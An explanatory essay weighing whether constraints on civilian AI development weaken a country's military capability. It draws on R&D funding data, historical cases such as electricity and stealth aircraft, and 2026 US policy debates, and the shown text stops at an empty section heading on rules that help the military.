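# Does constraining civilian AI development weaken national military capability?

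## The question and its terms

Many officials and company executives argue that a country which constrains its civilian AI industry weakens its own armed forces. They reason that militaries now get much of their technology from commercial firms, so a slower industry has less to sell them. The argument was prominent in US politics in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The Pentagon's top AI officer rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

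"Disarmament" is a strong word for a civilian company training its next model more slowly. It also conflates whether armed forces depend on civilian technology with whether a given constraint on that technology measurably reduces what they can do. Armed forces can depend on a technology without being weakened by every constraint on it. Armies depend on civilian farming, for example, but a new rule on food labels does not reduce soldiers' rations.

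"The Pentagon" here means the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since a September 2025 executive order (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

### Spin-off, spin-on and dual use

Spin-off is technology developed for the military that passes into civilian use, and spin-on is technology developed for civilian markets that passes into military use. *A Survey of Dual-Use Issues* (White, Bell and colleagues, 1996), a paper for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, cites the Air Force's KC-10A, a modified DC-10 airliner, as an example of spin-on. The same technology can also do both. Bailey (1993), in *Dual Use Technology*, observed that federal research money gave computers, semiconductors and jet engines their commercial start, and that the government could later benefit from the commercial versions "if the barriers to using commercial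 technology are overcome".

The spin-on thesis is that military strength now depends on a leading civilian technology industry, so holding that industry back weakens the military. This is a stronger claim than the observation that spin-on happens.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A US government commission quoted by White and colleagues thought that most of the important technologies of the early 1990s were dual-use if described generically enough. The commission also separated technologies from processes and products, classing imaging sensors as a dual-use technology, computer-aided design as a dual-use process and an aircraft engine as a dual-use product. That distinction matters for AI because a rule can take a product off the market while the know-how behind it stays available to any competent laboratory. White and colleagues add that an item can be dual-use even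 if only the civilian or only the military side ever uses it, for reasons of cost, performance or regulation. Calling AI dual-use therefore establishes that armed forces could use it, but not how much they do use it or what they would lose without it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the firms that build them. Its military use is already a clear case of spin-on. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in the military campaign Operation Epic Fury through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir.

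Military-civil fusion is China's state policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement. The Pentagon gets its commercial AI mostly by contract, and suppliers can ask for conditions.

### Who pays for research

Spin-on matters more than it once did because the Pentagon's share of world research and development (R&D) spending has shrunk so much. The Congressional Research Service traced six decades of change in R&D spending in *The Global Research and Development Landscape* (2021).

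| | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world R&D | 69% | 30% |
| Federal government's share of US R&D | 65% | 21% |
| Defence share of federal R&D | 81% | 49% |
| US defence R&D as a share of world R&D | 36% | 3.1% |

The fourth row is the product of the first three. The Congressional Research Service later put the 2020 figure at about 3%, as quoted in RF Globalnet's *Can The U.S. Remain The World's Leading Military Technology Developer?* Business's share of US R&D funding rose from 33% in 1960 to 71% in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2026) puts it at three-quarters and names China as the world's largest performer of R&D.

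Defence R&D grew in real terms over the period, and total federal R&D more than doubled, but research elsewhere grew faster, above all in other countries. US business research reached more than fifteen times its 1960 level.

Some of the fall also comes from an accounting change, since the US budget office stopped counting part of late-stage development as R&D from fiscal 2017. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, in *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, lists $148.1 billion of Pentagon budget authority under that heading for fiscal 2024, but counts only $96.7 billion of it as R&D. Scaling the 3.1% up by the same ratio, a crude correction, gives a little under 5%, still far below 36%.

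These shares are fairly loose evidence of dependence, because world R&D includes a great deal of work on drugs, cars and other things that armies buy in small amounts. According to an infographic from the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, much of the defence share's decline within federal research came from growth in biomedical funding, and the Pentagon is still the dominant federal funder of engineering research. For AI in particular, the dependence looks real, since private money and commercial markets drive the field. But funding shares don't show how a rule that delays a model affects military capability.

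### Five kinds of constraint

A constraint is any limit on civilian AI, whether a government imposes it or a firm adopts it. Constraints vary widely in how they affect the armed forces, and some may not affect them at all.

Rules on training limit which models a firm may build, or how fast. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips 2026) describes one such proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders, to pause AI development until Congress can create an oversight agency. Models blocked by such a rule are never built, so the armed forces can't use them either. A defence exemption is a clause that takes military or national-security uses out of a civilian law. It would help very little here if it only let the Pentagon use models that nobody had trained. It would have to let developers train models for the Pentagon alone, and someone would then have to pay for those models without revenue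 from civilian sales.

Rules on release govern when a finished model goes on sale. Because the model already exists, the Pentagon could in principle run it on classified networks while the public waits. The harm to the military is indirect, since later sales delay revenue and perhaps the model's successor. Delaying release may also help the military. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries need not break into Pentagon systems when they can extract the logic of the publicly released models on which those systems are built. They can do this through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another and lets a follower copy part of a leader's capability. A model that outsiders cannot query is harder to copy this way.

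Rules on use restrict what people may do with a model already on sale, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis. A recruiter and an intelligence analyst can use the same model under different rules, so the recruiter's rules may not affect the analyst. Such rules could affect the armed forces only through the market, if lower civilian sales lead the firm to invest less in its next model.

Export rules limit foreign sales of AI models or the chips used to train them. The home country's military keeps the access it had, but the seller loses revenue and the foreign buyer loses access. When the buyer is a military rival, the rules are usually meant to deny it that access.

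Firms can restrain themselves in two ways, with quite different effects. One is to slow their own development, as Amodei proposed, and Phillips reports that AI leaders are beginning to talk about a handshake agreement to do so. Governments may prefer encouraging such arrangements to passing laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House unveiled an accord with industry in late September, the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Such a slowdown affects the armed forces much as a training rule would, but it lacks the force of law.

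A firm can also sell to the military but set conditions on how it uses the product. These conditions affect the armed forces directly, without slowing civilian development. Anthropic tried to restrict military use of its technology, and a public feud with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed. According to the newspaper report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), the Air Force told contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month they learned that they could disregard the instruction for now. Much of the disruption in this case came from the Pentagon's ban on the supplier, not from the supplier's limits on use.

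### What "military capability" can mean

"National military capability" can mean fielded capability, which is what forces can do today with their equipment, software and trained people. It can also mean potential capability, which is what a country could field, given time, from its laboratories, factories and skilled workers. Either can be judged in absolute terms or relative to a rival's.

Suppose a country requires six months of testing before anyone, including its own army, may use a new model. The army gets the model in July instead of January. A rival that relies on distillation normally has its copy four months after release, so it gets the copy in November instead of May. From January to July, the first army's fielded, absolute capability is lower than it would otherwise have been. The country's potential is unchanged, because it still has the model, the engineers and the computers.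 Its lead over the rival is also unchanged, at four months.

If the rival instead trains its own models, its date stays in May and the first country's lead becomes a two-month lag. Most of the political argument is about capability in this relative sense. President Trump, for example, resisted checks on AI in September because he worried about losing America's edge over China.

### The chain the claim needs

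For a constraint on civilian AI to leave a country militarily weaker than its rivals, five things have to hold:

1. The constraint slows civilian AI.
2. The slower industry offers the military less.
3. The military would have used what is missing.
4. No substitute fills the gap.
5. Rivals do not slow as well.

Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would hold about a third of the time. The steps are probably not independent, and each is a matter of degree, so the calculation shows only that a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. Some versions of the claim need fewer steps. A claim about absolute capability alone can leave out rivals. When a firm refuses particular military uses, the first two steps are unnecessary, because the military loses something that the civilian market still has.

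A constraint may barely slow AI development. Phillips describes a developing consensus on requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch" that turns their products off, and a firm could probably build one without delaying its next model. Other constraints may slow the development of products the military was not seeking to buy, such as medical chatbots.

Whether the military would have used the missing technology depends on its adoption lag, the time between a technology's civilian release and its working use by armed forces. The Congressional Research Service records that in August 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, set up a programme to clear bottlenecks in security clearances, access to classified spaces, accreditation and testing. Even when the lag is long, a late release can still delay military use. If every model takes two years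 to reach the field, a model released three months late arrives three months late. The delay disappears only when finished models are already waiting for accreditation and that queue determines when they reach the field. Some uses have almost no queue. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, had more than 2 million users in one week, according to an official's account reported by Graham, but that figure is little evidence of how long it takes to get a model into a weapon system.

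Substitutes can come from another supplier or from the military's own research. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and that officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. This suggests that rival firms can often replace each other, though perhaps not for every task. Senior officials at the National Security Agency, which kept its access despite the ban, argued that finding and patching holes in the Pentagon's own systems would be far more difficult without Anthropic's Mythos model. They were arguing to keep a tool, so their claim is weaker evidence than a test against the alternatives would be. A constraint on every frontier firm at once would remove the option of switching.

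The military's own research seems to offer less protection against limits on civilian AI development. The Congressional Research Service counts $18.9 billion for science and technology, the early work that future systems draw on, out of about $141 billion in the main research and development accounts for fiscal 2025. The largest part of the $141 billion, $51.8 billion, went to upgrading systems already in the field or close to full production.

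How fast rivals develop AI depends partly on the constraining government, which can offer to slow down jointly or decline to. Altman has said that AI companies will need the government's help with international coordination. In November 2026 Trump rejected global regulation of AI while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's call is some reason to think a joint slowdown is negotiable, but it isn't evidence that Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did so alone.

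## The case that constraint weakens the military

Officials who hold this view tend to state only part of it, usually the part about China. In its strongest form, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. Armed forces deter and win wars partly by having better technology than their rivals.
2. In AI, civilian firms develop that technology and employ most of the people who understand it, and no defence ministry could replace them at a price it could bear.
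3. What a military can field therefore depends on how far civilian AI has advanced and how widely the country has learned to use it.
4. Constraints slow that progress, and a defence exemption cannot fully undo the damage, because military AI relies on civilian models, staff and revenue.
5. Rivals, above all China, will not accept the same constraints, and they are close enough behind to benefit.

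The conclusion is that constraining civilian AI leaves a country's armed forces weaker relative to its rivals' than they would otherwise be.

Supporters differ on what the military loses. In the supply version of the argument, it loses products it would have bought. In the economic-base version, it loses the engineers, factories and habits of a country that uses AI everywhere. In the race version, it loses time. Which constraints to avoid differs considerably from one version to another.

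### The supply version

The worry that constraining civilian industry leaves the armed forces less to buy is fairly recent. While American industry had a commanding lead, policymakers thought spin-offs from military research would be enough to preserve it. By about 1990, defence budgets were shrinking and foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, had caught up in several industries. Scholars began to ask instead what the military could take from civilian industry.

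Stowsky proposed redefining the military's role in developing technology in *From Spin-Off to Spin-On* (2005), a paper that first circulated in the early 1990s. In *Beyond Spinoff* (1992), Branscomb, Carter and colleagues argued that spin-off had never done much for commercial technology and was at best an expensive substitute for supporting it directly. They called for a critical reappraisal of the relationship between the military and industry. Richard Samuels's *Rich Nation, Strong Army* (1994) added the example of Japan, where policymakers treated civilian and military technology as a single stock of knowledge and large companies moved it between their civilian and military work.

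People who held this idea brought it to the Pentagon. William Perry, who became defence secretary in 1994, had earlier chaired a task force on national security whose members included Lewis Branscomb and Ashton Carter, who both helped write *Beyond Spinoff*. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies quotes Perry as saying that electronics, semiconductors and software mostly had commercial equivalents, so the Pentagon did not need "a defense-unique capability in those areas". Carter later became defence secretary too, and the Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit under him.

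The White House's *Second to None* (1995) made the idea official policy. The Pentagon was paying $10 for computer chips virtually identical to ones that sold commercially for $1. Commercial demand was driving progress in software, computers, semiconductors and telecommunications, and firms that worked only for the military were investing less in new technology than commercial firms. The White House wanted a single industrial base to serve both the military and commercial markets. In one trial, the Air Force aimed to save 30 to 50% by having circuit boards for its F-22 fighter made on a commercial production line that also made boards for trucks. The White House conceded that some products, such as conventional munitions and nuclear attack submarines, had no commercial counterpart.

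In 1995, the supply argument was about the Pentagon's own rules. The Pentagon had 31,000 specifications and standards for how suppliers must make and test military items, and many commercial firms refused to deal with it. The remedy was to change how the Pentagon bought. Today's version adds the claim that rules on civilian products also leave the military with less to buy, which the 1995 case does not establish.

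Closer ties with the military can also strain civilian industry, as they did in the 1990s. The Clinton administration's main dual-use programme, the Technology Reinvestment Project, spent about $440 million a year on matching funds for industry. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, found that political pressure made it hard to stop defence needs from crowding out commercial ones. If civilian industry is useful to the military because it follows its own large markets, steering it towards military needs may make it less useful.

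By 2021 the argument had moved on to AI. That year the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, described America's technological predominance as the backbone of its economic and military power and warned that this predominance was under threat. The Pentagon issued a new AI strategy in January 2026. Plummer reports in *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon's AI innovation pipeline* that early that year the Pentagon described AI as following the path that semiconductors, software and satellites had taken from civilian markets into defence. That history is slightly oversimplified because, as Bailey observed, federal research money gave semiconductors their commercial start.

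Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports AI rules, accepts that future military capability "will depend heavily on technologies developed outside the traditional defense industry". He still wants AI companies to meet baseline safety and governance standards before they can contract with the Pentagon, because he thinks firms will sell more readily to a customer whose rules are clear.

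### The economic-base version

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, political scientists then at Oxford, argue in *Engines of Power* (2021) that the military's purchases are only a small part of what it gets from civilian industry. They studied general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, spreads into many uses across many industries, and brings its full benefit only once other technologies have changed to fit it. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor, for instance, saved little energy. The large gains came after factories had reorganised so that each machine had its own motor. Aircraft engines don't qualify as general-purpose because they have too few uses.

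Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many modest improvements in communications, logistics, lighting and the control of weapons, more than through any one invention. It also makes the country's factories more productive, so they can produce more arms. Both effects take decades, because people need training and organisations have to change how they work. Most of the technology's uses, funding and skilled workers are in the civilian economy, so a military has to draw on that economy. Ding and Dafoe derive their "industrial dependency hypothesis" from this, which holds that a general-purpose technology gives an advantage to militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in it.

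Electricity is the test case. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, but in 1914 the Royal Navy's global network was still patchy. The German air force did not have a full set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

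Electricity was also slow to affect production, but its effect was very large. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was making 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe say cheap, plentiful electricity drove such surges.

One test of the dependency hypothesis compares Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. It had good electric mines, and in 1904 it was the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and relied on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian industry could not make these parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in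 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from their communications and captured 100,000 men.

Russia was poorer than Britain and might have lagged in any technology. Ding and Dafoe address this objection by looking at submarines, a narrower technology of the same period. Russia had 18 of them before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones, so general backwardness cannot explain the whole electrical gap. The comparison helps but is not conclusive, because even a poor country can train crews for 18 boats more easily than signallers for an army of millions, whatever the technology. The two technologies also overlapped, since Russian submarines depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can support only limited generalisation.

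In "Engines of Power", Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe predict that AI's largest military effects will come late. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, those effects might not come until around the 2050s, though they note some evidence that adoption is speeding up. They expect AI to matter more in intelligence, logistics, cyber operations and communications than in weapons. They also expect a wide supply of ordinary AI engineers to help a military more than star researchers or the most advanced models. US Central Command's use of Claude in 2026 does not refute the prediction about timing, because navies also used radio in war long before they had fully adopted it.

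Ding and Dafoe do not discuss regulating AI, so applying their theory to constraints requires inference. The most damaging constraint would probably be one that kept ordinary businesses from using AI or reduced the number of people who learn to work with it. Rules on hiring software or medical diagnosis barely matter in the supply version of the argument, but they could matter in this one if they stopped employers and hospitals from building up experience. A six-month delay to one frontier model would have little effect on a process that takes decades, if people kept using and learning from the models they already had.

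Even limits on civilian use can sometimes help the military. During the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian uses of electricity in key industrial centres so that war industries could have more of it. That was a wartime measure to ration something already in wide use, which makes it a poor model for rules on a young technology. But it shows that whether a constraint helps or hurts the military depends on what is scarce.

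Other scholars doubt that a strong civilian base gives a lasting military advantage. Ding and Dafoe cite Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz, who suggested that general-purpose technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards because private firms develop them, which would narrow the gap between militaries. Horowitz accepted that the cost of computing power might keep the best AI out of most countries' reach. The disagreement is partly about whether having a technology means being able to buy it or being able to reorganise around it. Few armies could reorganise themselves around electricity in 1900, even though anyone could buy a dynamo.

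### The race version

The race version of the argument concerns capability relative to China's, and its supporters believe the margin is already thin. In June 2026, former White House "AI czar" David Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose a six-to-nine-month lead over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*).

On those figures, a six-month pause that China ignored would use up between two-thirds and all of the lead. The more Chinese laboratories rely on distilling American models, the smaller the loss would be.

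Republican leaders in Washington made the same argument when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026) reported on 13 September that the House Speaker said "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development. Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), Johnson told reporters that a moratorium would make America lose its edge, with "serious national security implications for every American family". Trump shared Johnson's worry.

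Johnson's short remarks to the press left much unexplained. He also said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." But a voluntary slowdown would lose as much time as a compulsory one of the same length. His position makes more sense if he expected firms to slow down less than a law would require, or to speed up again as soon as China drew close. Or he may have objected more to government control than to delay. He expected Trump and Xi to "make commitments to one another" on AI when they met, but he rejected a transnational regulator.

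Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence, had already made the race version of the argument at greater length. In *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023), she opposed calls for a pause on AI development. She argued that American progress cannot be stopped, because the mathematics and skills are widespread and the commercial motives are strong. She also argued that trying to stop it would be a mistake, because China was working hard to surpass the United States, particularly in military AI. If China succeeded, she wrote, its forces could operate at a tempo that American forces could not match, and its cyber and electronic attacks on American networks would become more dangerous.

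The two arguments are in tension. If nobody can stop American AI, an attempted pause would do the armed forces little harm. Flournoy could reply that a pause might slow progress without stopping it, or might slow only the law-abiding firms that supply the Pentagon. Either reply is reasonable, but the harm then depends on how much a particular rule slows particular firms, which she does not estimate.

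She describes military AI models that predict when ships and fighter jets need maintenance and help analysts find tanks or missiles in thousands of hours of video that people once had to watch themselves. In a war over Taiwan, she argues, large numbers of cheap unmanned craft could partly make up for the long distances American forces would have to travel. She discloses that she has advised Shield AI and Rhombus Power, two companies whose military products she describes, so she is not a neutral source.

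Most of the obstacles she lists are inside the government. The Pentagon has too few people who can test or buy AI, its procurement staff are risk-averse, and Congress fixes budgets so far ahead that a tool that appears in 2023 may have to wait for the 2025 budget. She wants stronger safeguards on military AI, but her main recommendation is that the Pentagon adopt AI faster, which it could do with or without new rules on civilian firms.

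How quickly a military adopts AI can matter as much as its country's civilian lead. Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead, but American forces take 24 months to put a new model to work and Chinese forces take 18. American forces are only two months ahead. A constraint that delayed American models by three months would put them a month behind, and cutting three months from the Pentagon's adoption time would restore the two-month lead. Supporters of the race version can answer that the Pentagon should speed up adoption anyway, and that slow adoption is no reason to delay civilian models as well.

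Small leads would matter far more if they grew by themselves, for instance because a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. A few months lost now could then become years. If followers can easily catch up by copying, losing those months would matter much less.

Some people who want a slowdown accept much of the race version of this argument. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that Amodei called the possibility that China and other adversaries might not slow down too the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. Amodei also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against distillation, both meant to protect the American lead. The Chinese analysts Qi quotes saw both American camps as trying to hold China back, and one predicted that no company would really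 slow down. State media have an obvious interest in that reading, but it suggests that a joint slowdown would be hard to arrange.

### How defence exemptions can leak

A defence exemption may not be enough to answer the three versions of this case. *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (Cheverton, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why. Deborah Cheverton, who spent fifteen years at Britain's Ministry of Defence, wrote it for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. She compared AI rules in the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Singapore, and found little that applies directly to defence. But she argues that civilian rules can affect the military even with an exemption, because military and civilian users share the same technology, and she identifies three ways this can happen.

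The first is the market. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses but places duties on developers of general-purpose models, whoever uses them. Developers must provide technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content, and they have heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk". A defence contractor may build an exempt product on such a model, but only if the developer offers the model in Europe. Cheverton notes that Apple held back AI features from European users, which the company attributed to an EU competition law. Those features were for consumers, but a supplier of military software could make the same choice.

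Regulators could also use competition law to break up a dominant AI company that the military relies on. Britain's competition authority can now fine firms up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court, and it has proposed making general-purpose AI a priority. A break-up could weaken or strengthen the military, because it might disrupt one supplier but leave the armed forces with several to choose from.

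The second way Cheverton thinks civilian rules could affect the military is through the courts. The AI Act exempts the military broadly, but its exemptions for the police are narrower and more disputed. They allow some use of AI in criminal profiling and of facial recognition on recorded video, and Cheverton expects lawsuits over both. A ruling against these uses would not bind the military, but police and counterterrorism units use much of the same technology. If developers face legal uncertainty in police work, they may invest less in tools the military would also have used, or charge more for them because they have fewer customers. Courts might also apply ordinary civil law, such as contract liability rules, to the military's own use of AI outside operations.

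The third channel is hidden cost and risk. Someone in the supply chain has to pay for compliance, and conflicting technical standards raise the cost. Registers of AI models also create a security risk. A government can easily leave a military tool off a public register, but the register may still list the commercial or open-source model it is built on, and an adversary could learn something about the tool from that entry.

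Of these, Cheverton thinks rules on general-purpose models and limits on police use could have significant effects in the medium term. She gives lower priority to competition law, legal liability and registers, where she considers the effects uncertain and thinks the defence community need only keep watch. She thinks AI laws in American states are unlikely to affect military users directly.

She wants the military to support some civilian rules. Shared technical standards would let it adopt civilian products more cheaply, and borrowing civilian tools for assessing risk and safety could free money for capability or readiness. Common safety standards would also help where military and civilian aircraft that use AI share airspace.

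PrimerAI, an AI company that works in defence, sponsored the study, although the Atlantic Council says the authors alone are responsible for their analysis. Cheverton advises companies with dual-use products to press their views on regulators, advice that suits such a sponsor. The sponsorship is no reason to dismiss the three channels, which are plausible and easy enough to check. But she describes what rules could or might do and does not measure any losses. She names no military programme that a civilian AI rule has delayed and no supplier that has left the defence market because of one, either of which would be evidence of lost capability.

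## The case that constraint costs little or helps

People who think constraints cost the military little can accept that it buys a great deal of civilian technology. They need only show that a given constraint takes away little the armed forces would have used, or brings them something worth more. They make four arguments:

1. Exemption: civilian AI laws leave military uses alone.
2. Bottleneck: procurement, data and accreditation limit military AI more than the civilian frontier does.
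3. Specialisation: advanced weapons need knowledge that commercial technology does not supply.
4. Net benefit: rules can give the military safer suppliers, more competition among them and less exposure to attack.

Someone can accept one of these arguments without the others, and they partly conflict. If the Pentagon is too slow to use frontier models, or its best weapons depend little on them, then better-regulated frontier models won't help it much either.

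### Exemption

Legislators make the exemption argument mostly by writing exemptions into law, as the EU did when it excluded military uses from its AI Act. Cheverton's study supports the argument with respect to direct effects.

Exemptions work best when rules restrict how a model is used, because the model itself stays on sale. Supporters can answer much of Cheverton's warning about indirect effects by arguing that militaries could pay more for access. A developer that keeps its model off the European market could still license it to a European defence ministry at a higher price. This argument is stronger for a large buyer than for a small country's army, which a developer may not bother to serve.

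The argument is weakest for limits on training, which may leave no model to exempt.

### Bottlenecks inside the military

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026) sorts the obstacles that slow military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Civilian firms could help with the technical and industrial problems, but the Pentagon or Congress would have to solve most of the rest. He notes that the Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025, and he expects changing how the Army fights to be even harder.

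Steckler builds on two scholars whose work is also used on the other side of the debate. Michael Horowitz argued that the speed of adoption depends on how far a military can reorganise itself, as well as on money. Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion underlies the economic-base version of the case against constraint, but it also supports the bottleneck argument, because it implies that delaying the newest model does little harm.

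Kane and Chaudhry make a similar argument about frontier models. They think the Pentagon is short of skilled people, computing power, usable data, ways to evaluate models and the means to clear software quickly for its networks. A Pentagon board can waive many of the department's own rules, but waiving rules doesn't give it more engineers. An Army official quoted in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* said that speed came less from having the best algorithm than from fitting AI easily into existing work.

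None of these people claims that civilian rules are harmless. They want the Pentagon to reform itself, and Flournoy, who described many of the same obstacles, opposed a pause on AI. The bottlenecks alone don't show that constraints do little harm. Suppose AI firms release twelve useful models a year and the Pentagon can test and accredit only four. A rule that cuts releases to eight would still leave the Pentagon with four. But the Pentagon would presumably pick the best models, so a rule that delayed those would still hurt it.

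Steckler also gives figures suggesting that better models can matter despite the bottlenecks. According to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process each day from fewer than 100 to 1,000. Adding Claude to the Maven system raised that number to 5,000. This is a large gain from a commercial frontier model, but only in speed, and Steckler notes that faster targeting in Iran did not bring strategic success.

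Other gains come from AI that is far from the frontier. A Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. A pause on training the largest models would probably have little effect on such products.

Steckler expects that a total war against a rival such as China would bring the money and political will to lower most of the barriers. The state of civilian AI might then limit the military more than its own procedures. But he doubts that forces could catch up once fighting began. Mass-producing autonomous drones would require new factories and substitutes for Chinese parts, and using them well would require new doctrine and training. Much of this work has to be done in peacetime, whatever the rules on civilian AI.

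### Specialised knowledge

Gilli and Gilli (2019) give the best-developed version of the specialisation argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, which examines whether rising powers can cheaply copy their rivals' most advanced weapons. They concluded that copying was fairly easy a century ago but has since become very hard, because weapons are so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

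Complexity makes copying harder in two ways. The copier needs a far larger base of laboratories, test facilities and trained people before it can use foreign designs. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. Thousands of engineers each hold a small part of it, so stealing the blueprints or hiring one defector isn't enough. The United States struggled even to remake a material for its own nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. It found few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

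Gilli and Gilli's theory bears on constraint because it holds that the industrial base behind advanced weapons has also become more specific to weapons. In the First World War, car makers could switch to aircraft and tanks with their existing factories and skills. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Today some of the most important military technologies, such as stealth, often have no commercial use and require a precision that most civilian factories are not used to. A stealth aircraft can lose its low visibility to radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. Gilli and Gilli conclude that countries can no longer rely on their civilian industries to catch up in advanced weapons.

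Gilli and Gilli tested the theory on two rising powers. Imperial Germany matched Britain's new *Dreadnought* battleship within three to five years, partly by drawing on its steel and chemical industries. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. Its hackers took some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it spent about $22 billion on aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, but they judged it inferior to the American F-22, with weak engines and a shape too easy for radar to detect from the side and rear. They estimated that the J-20 cost only 14 to 20% less than the aircraft it imitated.

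The evidence on China's J-20 fighter ends around 2018, so it shows that copying was slow, not that it failed. China also began with a weak aircraft industry, which makes the J-20 a poor test of whether a strong civilian sector helps. Japan is a better test because it led the world in high technology in the 1980s and 1990s and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much. That is some reason to doubt that leading in civilian technology is enough to produce leading weapons.

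Gilli and Gilli were not writing about regulation, but their theory suggests that slowing civilian AI would do little to weaken the American lead in fighters or submarines, since that lead rests largely on the experience of defence firms. Andrea Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that dual-use components and globalisation would not soon deprive the American defence industry of its advantage. Both Gillis expected AI to follow the same pattern, in which countries would have to invest heavily and learn by trial and error before they could build it into weapons.

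But much military AI isn't part of a complex weapon. An analyst who uses a commercial model to sort reports doesn't need a supersonic wind tunnel, and a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation without knowing how its developers built it. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) similarly objects that much of the military technology that spreads is considerably easier to master than stealth fighters. Even for those fighters, Gilli and Gilli attribute most delays and problems to software. If commercial AI can help defence firms write and test that software, the most advanced civilian AI matters for complex weapons too.

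Defence contractors have their own version of the argument. In 2015 Wes Bush, then chief executive of Northrop Grumman, said that only defence firms would build stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and that commercial technology gives no security advantage because it is widely available. Hasik (2015), in *Don't Dis Commercial, Wes*, replied that countries differ in how well they can absorb and combine the same technology, so some gain more from it than others. Bush's claim is also awkward to use in defence of constraint, because even if a technology that every army can buy may give none of them an advantage, an army that alone lacked it would be at a serious disadvantage.

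Investors disagree about this as well. Jake Chapman has called reliance on dual-use technology "a trap", because commercial interests and timing can override defence needs. Gene Keselman and Fiona Murray, who work with start-ups at MIT, replied in War on the Rocks in January 2025 that they worried barriers to dual-use firms hold back work on security. Even if Chapman is right and the Pentagon should pay for more technology of its own, losing commercial technology could still harm it.

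### Rules that help the military

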